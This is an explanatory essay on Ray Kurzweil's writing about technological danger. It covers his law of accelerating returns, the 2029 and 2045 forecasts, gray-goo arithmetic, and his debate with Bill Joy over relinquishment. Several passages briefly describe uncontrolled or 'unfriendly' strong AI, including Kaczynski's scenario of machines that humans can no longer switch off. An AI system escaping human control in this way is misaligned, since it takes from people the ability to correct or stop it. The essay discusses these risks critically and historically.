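# Ray Kurzweil on the dangers of AI, 2005 to 2024

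## Ray Kurzweil and the law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, is an American inventor and author. He is best known for claiming that technology improves exponentially and will let humans exceed the limits of their biology by the middle of this century. He has written about the dangers of artificial intelligence for more than two decades. He thinks that the dangers are real and that some could end human life, but that broad limits on the technology would be a mistake. Much of his reasoning for this position is based on a theory about the pace of technical change, which he calls the law of accelerating returns.

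Kurzweil's parents, both artists, had fled the Holocaust. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls deciding at five to become an inventor and, at twelve, buying parts in Manhattan's surplus electronics shops to build his own computing devices. He later led the development of the first optical character recognition system to read print in any font, won the National Medal of Technology, co-founded Singularity University (which teaches executives about the near future) and joined Google in 2012. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, in IEEE Spectrum, acknowledges his genius but complains that most of his predictions have too many loopholes to test. He says he still holds a conviction he took from the boys' adventure books he read at eight, that for any problem people face there is an idea that will solve it, and that they can find it. His proposals for handling dangerous technology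 rely a good deal on that conviction.

### The law, step by step

The theory started as a business tool. In the 1970s Kurzweil noticed that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, even when the engineers get them to work. He began to model how fast electronics, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design for the world that would exist when a product came out. By the end of the 1990s the models had grown into a general theory, and Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues for it roughly like this:

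1. An evolutionary process uses what one stage produced to make the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, and do it faster each time. Progress therefore multiplies by a constant factor in each period, where linear growth would only add a constant amount.
2. Technology is a process of this kind, and it continues biological evolution. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gives the chain in brief: evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use technology to create its successors.
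3. Success attracts money. As computing gets cheaper people spend more on it, and the spending speeds up the next improvement. The growth rate itself then grows, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth.
4. Every particular method (he says "paradigm") eventually runs out. When it does, engineers switch to another one and the growth goes on.

Exponential growth is easy to miss while it is small. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake owner who sees lily pads covering less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, the pads cover the lake and the fish are dead. He thinks forecasters make the same mistake because any short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, and they extend that line.

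Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law, the observation that engineers fit twice as many transistors on a chip about every two years, covers only the last part of that curve. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors came before the chip, and growth continued through each change.

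He also offers a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, d*W*/d*t* = *cW*, and the solution of that equation is an exponential. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the constant *c* becomes a growing quantity and the result is a double exponential. (The solution he prints has the square of time in the exponent, which is slower growth than that, but his set-up does yield what he claims for it.)

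The argument depends on the assumption that *V* keeps pace with *W*. Kurzweil calls this conservative, since independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But if each gain in power takes more new knowledge than the last, so that *V* rises only with the square root of *W*, then *W* grows with the square of time and *V* grows linearly. Growth is then no longer explosive, even though the feedback loop remains. The loop by itself therefore proves rather little, and the case for the law has to come from the record of how strong the returns have been so far, and from whether they will stay that strong.

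### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted figure comes from applying the law to technology as a whole. He estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will produce about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

The figure follows from a rate of progress that doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year, it is 2 by 2010, 4 by 2020, and 1,024 by 2100, after ten doublings. If each decade counts at its closing rate, the first contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the last 10,240. The sum is 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

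That method gives a high total because it applies each decade's closing rate to the whole decade, although the rate is reached only at the end. Using each decade's opening rate gives 10 × (1 + 2 + ... + 512) = 10,230 years, exactly half as many. If the rate rises smoothly, the total lies in between.

| How each decade counts | 20th century | 21st century |
|---|---|---|
| At its closing rate | 20 years | 20,460 years |
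| At its opening rate | 10 years | 10,230 years |
| Rising smoothly | 14 years | about 14,760 years |

Kurzweil seems to have used the closing rate, because his 2005 figure for the whole twentieth century is about twenty years. Under every method, the twenty-first century has 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, which fits the other way he states the claim, as a ratio of about a thousand. Most of that progress comes late in the century. Half of the 20,460 years fall in the 2090s, and even this generous method gives only 460 years by 2045.

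Kurzweil also applied the law to the dangers of technology. He often shared a platform with Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who wanted to give up some of the most hazardous research. At one debate a Nobel laureate dismissed Joy's fears, saying that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years off. Kurzweil agreed that it would take 100 years at the current rate of progress, but said that because progress was accelerating it would take only 25. That figure follows if the rate doubles every decade and each period is counted at its closing rate (20 + 40 + 5 × 8 = 100), though a smooth rise gives 30 years. The law implies that the dangers are close as well as the benefits, and Kurzweil never denied this.

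Kurzweil wrote that the world would make another twenty years of progress in fourteen years, and the same again in seven. In *Appendix L*, Michael Bess keeps halving the length of each cycle and finds that after about 27 years the changes of the whole twentieth century would fit into eight hours, which he calls palpably absurd. But Kurzweil assumes that the rate of progress doubles once a decade, and at that rate the cycles shorten more slowly. A twentieth century's worth of change would still take about three years in 2027. By 2100 it would take about a week, so Bess's objection has some merit for later dates.

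A more serious problem is that "progress" has no unit of measurement. Anyone can check computing speed per dollar, but the claim that progress in general doubles depends on the spacing of milestones that someone has to choose, from the first cells through the wheel to the World Wide Web. The figure of 20,000 years is best read as a vivid way of saying that there will be much more progress than people expect.

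### Whether exponentials last

The standard objection is that exponential growth always stops. Rabbits introduced to Australia, for example, multiply until they run short of food and space, and then their growth curve flattens into an S. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that Kurzweil knows this but expects present trends to continue until they reach fundamental physical limits. Aaronson is much less optimistic that they will.

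Kurzweil concedes that exponential growth in any single method eventually levels off. In 2001 he wrote that Moore's law follows an S-curve and would end by 2019. But he argues that long-run growth consists of many S-curves, each taking over as the last one flattens, and that this had already happened at least four times in computing. He expected the next to come from three-dimensional chips. He also argues that an evolutionary process draws on its own accumulated order and the variety of its surroundings, neither of which runs out the way grass does for rabbits. Matter and energy do limit computation, but according to his models civilization will not come near that limit this century.

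This answer is decent for computing, where the handovers from one technology to the next are on record. But it generalizes from four cases in which a successor happened to be available, and nothing in the law guarantees that there will be another. Kurzweil applies the law to all of technology, and the answer is weaker for fields with no such record.

### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil derives two dates from the theory and has held to them ever since. The first is 2029, for AI at human level. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, considers hardware and software separately. He put the capacity of the human brain at about 10 quadrillion calculations per second and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much by 2020. For the software, he expected brain scanning to give researchers working models of every region of the brain by the mid-2020s, and engineers to borrow the brain's methods. He concluded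 that machines would reach human level by the end of the 2020s, and that in 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges take it for a person. Because he assumes that computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error in the hardware estimate would shift the date by less than seven years. An error about the software could delay it by any amount of time, and the model has no term for that.

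The second date is 2045, when Kurzweil expects the Singularity. Machines at human level would instantly share what they learn and improve their own design in ever shorter cycles. He estimates that the machine intelligence created in 2045 alone would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized the idea in 1993, naming superhuman machines as the likely cause.

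Kurzweil stands apart in expecting people to merge their brains with the machines, so that the new intelligence remains part of human civilization. In the 2001 essay he wrote that progress "will literally get out of our control", and that people are under an illusion if they believe they can pull the plug. He was referring to people who remain unenhanced. He thought they would find the superhuman minds to be something like transcendent servants, able to satisfy an unenhanced person's every wish with a trivial part of their power. He gave this as his view of the likely outcome, and much of his later confidence depends on it.

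The word "singularitarian" is older than Kurzweil's use of it. Mark Plus, a writer in the Extropian movement of technological optimists, coined it in 1991 for anyone who believes in a Singularity. Others then narrowed it to activists who work to bring about a good Singularity, and in 2000 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a set of principles based on that meaning. Kurzweil's less demanding definition covers anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. He counted himself as one, and called a chapter of his 2005 book "Ich bin ein Singularitarian".

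### Why he thinks that nothing will derail it

Kurzweil argues that a war or a slump would not upset forecasts like these, and he begins with an analogy from physics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. In his view, nobody can say which company or project will succeed either, but the combined result of thousands of them follows a smooth curve, so no single failure matters much.

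He then appeals to history. In the eighth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that complexity on Earth has increased in a smooth acceleration, through asteroid strikes and major wars. He has computing power doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, a period that includes both world wars. Aaronson's account differs slightly, in that Kurzweil admits the curves hit snags such as the Depression and the Second World War. These events may have slowed the acceleration, but they didn't stop it. Kurzweil thinks only a worldwide totalitarian government that gave up the very idea of progress could do that, and he considers it unlikely because cheap communication spreads knowledge and favours democracy.

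This is fairly good evidence about wars and slumps, but it is close to worthless as evidence about the worst dangers, since a catastrophe that ended civilization would have left nobody to draw the graph. Kurzweil partly concedes this when he discusses existential risks, a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for risks of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A terrorist's nuclear bomb in one city would be horrible but not existential, while an all-out thermonuclear war might qualify. Kurzweil writes that people cannot proceed by trial and error with existential risks.

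Kurzweil considers two alternatives to trial and error. The precautionary principle, in his wording, is that if the consequences of an action are unknown, and some scientists see even a small risk of a profoundly negative result, it is better not to act. The philosopher Max More proposed replacing it with the proactionary principle, under which people must weigh the risks of acting against the risks of not acting, including the disease and poverty that a delayed technology would have relieved. Kurzweil sides with More on biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, but he applies the precautionary principle to very powerful particle accelerators, because some physicists have worried that one could set off a chain reaction that destroys the Earth. He thinks this most unlikely, but still wants scientists to analyse the danger carefully before they run any new class of experiment.

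## The 2005 chapter on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Kurzweil discussed the dangers at length in the eighth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, "The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR". GNR stands for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By robotics he mostly meant strong AI, his term for AI at or above human level. He thought the dangers of genetics had arrived by 2005, and that nanotechnology and strong AI would be everywhere in two to three decades.

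In the mid-1980s, while working on his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil already worried that skilled people with fairly common equipment could alter bacteria and viruses to make new diseases. He deliberately left the subject out because he did not want to give the wrong people ideas, and he dreaded hearing on the radio one day that the perpetrators of a disaster had credited him. Critics then complained that the book covered the benefits but not the pitfalls, which he accepts as fair. By 1997, when he began *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the public had heard enough about engineered germs (he mentions *Outbreak*, a 1995 film about a new virus) that he felt free to discuss them. Bill Joy read that manuscript and was so alarmed that he wrote the magazine article that began their long debate.

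Kurzweil's silence probably protected nobody from the most capable attackers, since he later learned that Soviet weapons scientists had been doing this work all along. By 2005 he doubted that secrecy could achieve much. He describes a fifteen-year-old who used designs from the Web to build a disturbingly accurate papier-mâché model of an atomic bomb for a school project in 2000. The boy reported finding 563 pages of bomb designs. The authorities tried to have them removed, which Kurzweil compares to sweeping back the ocean with a broom. He still gives no web addresses. But if dangerous knowledge will spread anyway, people need defences against those who have it, and most of the chapter is about such defences.

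### Engineered viruses

Natural viruses rarely spread easily and also kill most of the people they infect. Colds and flu spread easily, while HIV is deadly but harder to catch. Smallpox was both contagious and deadly, but it had existed long enough for people to develop a vaccine. People also differ genetically, so some tend to survive any natural outbreak. Bubonic plague was a catastrophe, but about two thirds of Europe's population survived. Kurzweil fears that an engineered virus could get past both inherited resistance and existing vaccines. If it also had a long incubation period, carriers would infect many others before anyone noticed. He thinks such a virus might be an existential risk.

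He illustrates the scale of the problem with Dark Winter, a war game whose planners estimated that a deliberate release of ordinary smallpox in three American cities could kill a million people, even though smallpox has a known vaccine.

Kurzweil's more hopeful example is SARS, the virus that spread around the world by air travel in 2003 and killed an estimated 14 to 20 percent of the people it infected. Health workers contained it partly with the very old methods of quarantine and face masks. But researchers had also sequenced its genome within 31 days, which gave doctors a test for finding carriers. Kurzweil says the same job took fifteen years for HIV. (This figure is much too high. Researchers isolated HIV in 1983 and published its sequence in 1985, which was still far slower than for SARS.) He concludes that most viruses are grave dangers but not existential ones. However, SARS was a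 natural virus, so the episode is little evidence of how well the same methods would work against an intelligent enemy.

### The nanobot arithmetic

Kurzweil hoped that nanobots, robots too small to see, would one day clear disease from the body and repair DNA. They would be useful only in the trillions, and the practical way to make that many is for each one to copy itself, as cells do. If the mechanism that stops the copying failed, the result would resemble cancer, except that the nanobots could use any living thing as raw material. This is because their designs rely heavily on carbon, which is abundant in living things. The scenario is usually called "gray goo".

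Kurzweil estimates how long runaway nanobots would need to consume all life on Earth:

1. The biomass contains about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms.
2. One nanobot contains about 10⁶ carbon atoms.
3. Turning all that carbon into nanobots therefore makes 10⁴⁵ / 10⁶ = 10³⁹ of them.
4. Starting from one nanobot, this takes about 130 doublings, since 2¹³⁰ is roughly 1.4 × 10³⁹.
5. At 100 seconds per doubling, the total is 13,000 seconds, or about three and a half hours.

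The 100-second figure comes from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. ("Ecophagy" means the eating of an ecosystem.) Freitas imagined a machine of about 70 million atoms with two arms, each able to place about a million atoms per second. He considered 100 seconds a reasonable minimum for such a machine to copy itself.

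Kurzweil's carbon figure is far too high because he counted all the organic carbon on Earth as biomass, and most of that is buried in rock. The estimate Freitas uses for living things is more than ten thousand times smaller. But Kurzweil correctly remarks that the answer is not very sensitive to the exact inputs. A thousandfold error changes it by only ten doublings, or 17 minutes.

| | Kurzweil's inputs | Freitas's inputs |
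|---|---|---|
| Carbon in the biomass | 10⁴⁵ atoms | about 5.5 × 10⁴⁰ atoms |
| Size of one nanobot | 10⁶ carbon atoms | about 7 × 10⁷ atoms of all kinds |
| Copies needed | 10³⁹ | about 7 × 10³² |
| Doublings | 130 | 109 |
| Time at 100 seconds each | 3.6 hours | 3.0 hours |

Kurzweil thought the nanobots would need weeks to circle the globe, rather than the calculated three and a half hours. The calculation assumes that every nanobot always has food within reach, but nanobots that start in one place soon use up what is around them. After that, only those at the edge can keep multiplying, and they travel slowly because they are so small. Freitas gets a similar estimate of about 30 days from a single starting point, assuming the wind carries them at 10 metres a second. With a hundred starting points spread evenly over the Earth, the estimate falls to about three days.

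An attacker could avoid the delay. In Kurzweil's worst case, the nanobots first spread for several weeks while using only one carbon atom in every 10¹⁵, far too few for anyone to notice. Then they all multiply where they are. Since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, they need only fifty doublings to consume the biomass, which take about ninety minutes. As in the lily pond example, very little would seem to happen for most of that time, but there would be much less warning. With 17 minutes left, the nanobots would have consumed a tenth of one percent of the biomass.

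Freitas found that waste heat would limit the nanobots more tightly than travel would, a constraint Kurzweil's main text doesn't mention. Building a kilogram of nanobots out of living matter would release around 100 megajoules, and the planet can shed heat only at a limited rate. To keep the average surface temperature below 300 kelvin (27°C), the swarm would have to slow down after converting 0.001 percent of the biomass. The last 17 doublings would then take about seven months, compared with 28 minutes in Kurzweil's arithmetic. A swarm slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need about 20 months. A faster one would run hotter, so satellites could spot it sooner. Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch every scenario he examined at an early stage.

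This makes the ninety-minute attack much less plausible as a way of turning all life into nanobots. If the final doubling took even 1,000 seconds, the surface would reach about 2,000 kelvin, which would kill everyone living there but would also burn the nanobots' food supply before they could eat it. Freitas concedes that defence is harder if the attacker only wants to destroy life, because the nanobots can multiply quietly, stop copying themselves and then do the damage. By then the defenders can rely only on what they prepared beforehand. He thinks a machine able to eat every kind of living matter is very unlikely to arise by accident, since engineers would have to work long and deliberately to build one. The main worry should therefore be malice, as it is with viruses.

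### One window after another

Kurzweil used "window" to mean a period in which attackers can do something that defenders cannot yet stop. He expected nanotechnology to close the window opened by genetics, and robotics to close the one opened by nanotechnology.

Kurzweil expected the danger from engineered viruses to end in the 2020s, when doctors would have nanobots able to destroy any virus. But self-replicating nanobots would be a greater danger than the viruses, because nanobots would be thousands of times stronger and faster than anything biological. He expected strong AI to end that danger too, because it would be clever enough to keep the defences ahead of the attackers. He wrote that "unfriendly" AI, meaning strong AI whose goals are hostile or indifferent to people, was an "even more compelling existential risk".

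There is no fourth technology to protect people from strong AI. Kurzweil acknowledges this in the imaginary conversation that ends the chapter. He offers the good news that strong AI will protect people from malicious nanobots. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine breaker, replies that this assumes the AI is on their side, and Kurzweil answers, "Indeed."

Kurzweil says much less about how AI itself could go wrong. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard found it puzzling that the book's pages on dangers contain scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI. He thought Kurzweil's own remedy should apply to AI too, with people investing in AIs that obey regulations and can help find the ones that don't.

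The sequence also depends heavily on timing. The nanobots that cure viral disease use the same technology as those that might run wild, so the danger from nanobots begins more or less when the danger from viruses ends. Kurzweil's dates keep the gap between nanobots and AI short, with nanobot medicine in the 2020s and human-level AI in 2029. He doesn't discuss what would happen if AI came late or arrived before the nanobots. If it came late, people would live with dangerous nanobots for years without the protection he was counting on. If it came first, they would face the worst danger on his list while engineered viruses were still a threat.

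### The defence programme

Kurzweil's most urgent recommendation in 2005 was to spend far more on defensive technology, with most of the money going to antiviral drugs. He had already asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year, which he put at less than 1 percent of the American economy. He expected new threats to come too quickly for scientists to design a separate cure for each, so he favoured general methods that would work against many viruses. His best candidate was RNA interference, which blocks the activity of chosen genes, because nearly every infection depends on gene activity at some stage. He also wanted a worldwide programme of random, confidential blood tests to catch unknown germs early, and a stronger World Health Organization to coordinate the response.

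Along with the spending, he proposed faster approval of new treatments. Scientists trying to stop terrorists must submit their work to the US Food and Drug Administration, as terrorists do not, and he says that approval takes five to ten years. He complains that one death in a gene-therapy trial can hold up a whole field, while officials give little weight to the people who die waiting for the treatment. The complaint has some force, but his main example is badly wrong. He says that each year's delay in heart treatments causes a million American deaths, which is more than heart disease caused in 2005. He also goes too far in claiming that regulations do not impede malevolent use, since rules about who may keep dangerous germs make an attacker's work harder.

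The central proposal for nanotechnology is a planetary immune system. Sentinel nanobots would watch for rogue replicators in the environment and in human bodies, and would summon defenders to destroy any they found. Some writers call these defenders "blue goo". Kurzweil expected engineers to start building specific defences in the late 2010s, and politicians to argue about the immune system through the 2020s and 2030s.

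Freitas calculated that inspecting every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would require some 10²¹ monitoring robots, with a total volume of only about 1,000 cubic metres. They would detect a milligram of hostile nanobots in a redwood tree within a tenth of a second. Against airborne nanobots, he proposed launching 88 kilograms of defenders from each of a million sites to drag a fine net down through the atmosphere in about a day. These are theoretical calculations for machines that nobody knew how to build, but they suggest that the quantity of defenders needed would not be the obstacle.

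Freitas and Kurzweil disagreed about whether the defenders should be able to replicate. Freitas preferred stockpiles of defenders that cannot, because these add little risk of their own. Kurzweil agreed that this would work for a while, but thought that replicating attackers would eventually overwhelm any fixed number of defenders, so the defenders would need to replicate too.

Engineers could also build safeguards into nanobots from the start. In the "broadcast architecture", which the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle devised, nanobots do not carry the instructions for copying themselves and must get them from a secure central server, so the copying stops when the server stops sending them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Freitas and Merkle, reports the term "autoproductive" for a broader class of machines that can replicate but lack some essential function and so always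 need outside help. Kurzweil thought such safeguards would probably prevent accidents, but he did not expect them to stop a determined attacker, citing how easily people had broken the copy protection on music files.

Joy had objected that a planetary immune system could attack the world it was meant to protect, as a human immune system does in autoimmune disease. Kurzweil answers that nobody would choose to live without an immune system for that reason, since a person without one would die within weeks. In the closing conversation, Kurzweil has Charles Darwin raise a harder version of the objection, that protective nanobots spread throughout the biomass are what an attacker needs for the quiet first stage, and a hacker would only have to switch on their copying. Kurzweil replies, "we'll have to be careful about that, won't we?"

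Kurzweil also says in passing that software security will be critical to human survival, which is a major concession. The comparison with the body shows that people might need such a system, but not that it would be safe. The stakes are also very different, because an autoimmune disease harms one patient, while a fault in the planetary system could harm everyone at once.

The programme would also reduce privacy. Kurzweil expected people to have software running in their bodies and brains by the 2020s, and he thought governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it. He acknowledged that the potential for abuse was obvious and called for a compromise, but did not specify one.

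### Software viruses and the limits of trial and error

Kurzweil's main evidence that defences can keep up is the history of computer viruses. When this new kind of self-replicating program appeared, some people feared that it would eventually destroy the networks it spread through. Programmers responded to each new virus and gradually built up something like an immune system. The damage has been a small fraction of what people gain from computers. Programmers achieved this in an industry with almost no regulation, where the knowledge needed for defence was freely available, and Kurzweil uses their success to argue against giving up whole fields of research.

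Kurzweil says the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone only strengthens his argument. He reasons that most people who write them would not release them if they expected deaths, so a lethal technology should attract fewer attackers, and society would respond to it far more seriously. He adds that some software failures can already kill, since computers run emergency call centres and help to land aircraft.

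The point about fewer attackers is a good one. If a defence stops 999 out of every 1,000 attacks, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent against a thousand independent attacks, but only 1 percent against ten. Still, a single successful attack is enough if the threat is existential, and defenders don't control how many attackers there are.

A more serious limit of the precedent is that programmers beat viruses by trial and error. Somebody released a virus, it infected some machines, and programmers studied it and sent out a fix that protected everyone else. The early victims usually recovered. Kurzweil takes this as his model for the defence programme, but he rules out trial and error for existential risks, which he says require "the highest possible level of confidence" in the strategy.

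Kurzweil writes that society's highest priority should be to keep defensive technology one or more steps ahead of destructive technology, "or at least no more than a quick step behind". Being a quick step behind is good enough for computer viruses, and perhaps for a disease like SARS, but it would be useless against nanobots that finish their attack in ninety minutes. Kurzweil acknowledges this when he insists that the immune system against them must be in place before the attack begins. Yet he also thought it premature in 2005 to develop specific defences against nanobots, because people had only a general idea of what they would be defending against. Engineers would therefore have to learn enough about dangerous replicators to stop them before encountering one, and get the defence right the first time. Kurzweil doesn't fully address this problem, though he admits that no strategy available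 in 2005 could offer complete assurance of success.

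## The quarrel over relinquishment and the limits Kurzweil accepted

If nobody can be sure that the defences will be ready in time, people could decide not to build the most dangerous technologies. Bill Joy proposed this in 2000 under the name "relinquishment", and he and Kurzweil debated for years how much people should give up.

The debate began in September 1998 in a hotel bar at Lake Tahoe, where Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle were continuing an argument they had just had on stage at a conference about whether a machine could be conscious. Joy, who had missed the session, cared less about consciousness than about Kurzweil's claim that intelligent robots were coming soon. He had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

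One passage in it troubled Joy most. Its author argued that people would hand over one decision after another to machines, because the machines decided better, until turning them off would amount to suicide. If a small elite kept control of the machines instead, it would no longer need anyone else. When Joy turned the page, he learned that the author was Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but still saw some merit in the reasoning. He discussed it with friends, and one of them, the computer designer Danny Hillis, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which did not reassure Joy. In October 1999 he gave a short talk at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, and Wired magazine ran a longer version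 the following April.

### What Joy proposed

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that the technologies he feared would be easier to obtain than twentieth-century weapons. Building an atomic bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required large facilities. Someone could release an engineered germ or a rogue nanobot with little more than knowledge, and it would then copy itself. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also noted that governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit, and there was no profit in publicizing the dangers. He was more uneasy because decades of trying to make computers reliable had convinced him that engineers tend to overestimate their design abilities.

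Joy did not think defences could be ready in time, and he expected developing them to be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. He saw prevention as the remaining option and wanted "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous", which meant not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy modeled relinquishment on arms control. The United States had abandoned biological weapons on its own and without preconditions, because they take enormous effort to create but are easy for rogue states or terrorists to copy. Governments later agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Joy wanted similar inspections for the new technologies, on a much larger scale. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary. He admitted that verification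 would be hard, since the same research can be used for medicine or weapons, and that people would lose some privacy.

Joy and Kurzweil held fairly similar views on the size of the danger. Joy quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", but adding that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

Kurzweil later cited a New York Times report that about ten thousand articles had discussed the essay. In one of the harsher replies, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More, who wrote the proactionary principle, accused Joy of ignorance of earlier thinking and of being unrealistic about relinquishment. The debate reached Congress in April 2003, at a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. The official record, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003), credits Joy with energizing the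 debate but adds that many experts thought his fears belonged in science fiction. Kurzweil was one of the four witnesses, but Joy did not testify. Another witness, the political theorist Langdon Winner, recalls that he alone questioned the basic case for supporting nanotechnology over other national needs (Winner, 2003).

### How much Joy wanted to give up

In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) described Joy's prescription as halting progress in broad fields such as nanotechnology. He corrected this in his book two years later. Joy had told him in a private e-mail that he never meant broad relinquishment and wanted to limit the technologies that are too dangerous without prohibiting everything. Joy was by then a venture capitalist who invested in nanotechnology for renewable energy, though he did want a ban on self-replicating nanotechnology.

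The essay mostly supports Joy's account. He wrote about relinquishing "certain" technologies within the three fields, and thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably good. He also expected inspectors to distinguish relinquished work from legitimate work, which makes sense only if the legitimate work continues. But the essay was easy to misread, because he never specified which research should stop and closed by asking readers to look beyond perpetual economic growth.

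The environmentalist Bill McKibben, one of the first to warn about global warming, did want to stop much more. He thought the world had enough wealth and technological capability and should not pursue more of either. In his book *Enough* he compared technology to beer. One beer is good and two may be better, but a person who drinks eight will almost certainly regret it. Kurzweil replied that McKibben was ignoring the suffering that further progress could relieve. He had in mind cures for cancer and an end to poverty, whereas the beer comparison suggests extra goods that people don't need. His reply is fair to anyone who thinks the world already has enough, but it doesn't answer Joy, who agreed that the benefits were enormous.

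| What people would give up | Who wanted it | Kurzweil's view |
|---|---|---|
| All modern technology | Kaczynski | Neither desirable nor feasible |
| Further technical progress | McKibben | Ignores the suffering that remains |
| A whole field, such as nanotechnology | Joy, as many readers understood him | Untenable |
| Particular dangerous devices or publications | Joy, by his own account | Part of a responsible policy |

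Broad relinquishment means giving up a whole field. Kurzweil called the narrower kind "fine-grained" relinquishment, and he and Joy argued largely about where to draw the line between the two.

### Whether it would take a totalitarian state

Kurzweil's case against broad relinquishment starts from the claim that nobody can separate the dangerous fields from the rest of technology. He supports this with another passage from Kaczynski, who wrote that people cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. Medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich economy. Kurzweil agreed, but unlike Kaczynski he thought technology as a whole was worth having.

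Kurzweil saw nanotechnology as the result of engineers continuing to make things smaller. He told Congress that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so most of it would count as nanotechnology by the 2020s. (In his 2005 book the factor is about four.) He argued that hundreds of projects contribute to this trend, each with a commercial purpose, and that each step is harmless in itself. Governments could therefore stop nanotechnology only by stopping nearly all technical work, which he thought would take a totalitarian world government.

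The arms-control treaties are the best reply. Governments that joined the Biological Weapons Convention banned one use of biology without closing their biology departments or needing a world government. Joy also cites the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, which proposed that countries hand their dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. The historian Richard Rhodes thought this plan offered a way to prevent a secret arms race without an armed world government.

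But governments never adopted that plan, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the convention. Such treaties can limit a technology without tyranny, but a government that cheats may go undetected.

Kurzweil is probably right that a ban on all nanotechnology would threaten a free society, since officials would have to police the making of anything very small. A ban only on machines that copy themselves in the wild would require far less policing. His own defence programme also weakens his objection, because it includes official monitoring of the software in people's brains, and a free society that can survive that can probably survive laboratory inspections.

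He also called relinquishment economic suicide for any individual, company or nation that tried it. That is a good argument against stopping alone, but it is weaker against a treaty that also binds competitors, and Joy was asking for treaties.

### Whether the work would go underground

Kurzweil also argued that abandoning a field would drive it underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would constrain the work. The least responsible people, such as terrorists, would end up with all the expertise. A ban would make the world more dangerous even if most scientists obeyed it.

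Recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, is the obvious test case for this. In the mid-1970s, biologists including Maxine Singer and Paul Berg worried that somebody might put genes for poisons into a germ that spreads as easily as the common cold. They called for a halt to the riskiest experiments until scientists could agree on safety rules. In 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines, including containment measures and bans on certain kinds of experiment, and the work resumed.

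Kurzweil tells this story approvingly. He says scientists followed the guidelines strictly and reported no accidents in the next thirty years. He doesn't mention anyone taking the halted experiments underground, although his general argument would lead one to expect it. But the biologists had asked for the halt themselves, it lasted only months, and there was not yet much money in the field. The episode is good evidence that a short, narrow pause can hold, but we can infer little from it about whether companies would obey a permanent ban on something profitable.

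The Soviet weapons programme gives Kurzweil's argument only limited support. It shows that a government can do forbidden work in secret, but broad relinquishment can't have caused that work, because civilian biology was legal and thriving everywhere at the time.

This argument also conflicts somewhat with the one about totalitarianism. If medicine can advance only with the whole technological economy around it, the same should be true of a secret nanotechnology laboratory. Its staff would have no new papers to read, no ordinary suppliers and few trained recruits, so they would probably make slow progress. Kurzweil's warning is much more convincing for genetics, which needs only fairly common equipment.

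### Defenders and patients

Kurzweil thought Joy's essay was so effective because Joy described future dangers as if someone had released them into the unprepared world of 2000. He argued that people would be improving their defences all along, and that giving up the pursuit of knowledge in broad areas would be the surest way to stop them from doing so. He again cited the defeat of computer viruses.

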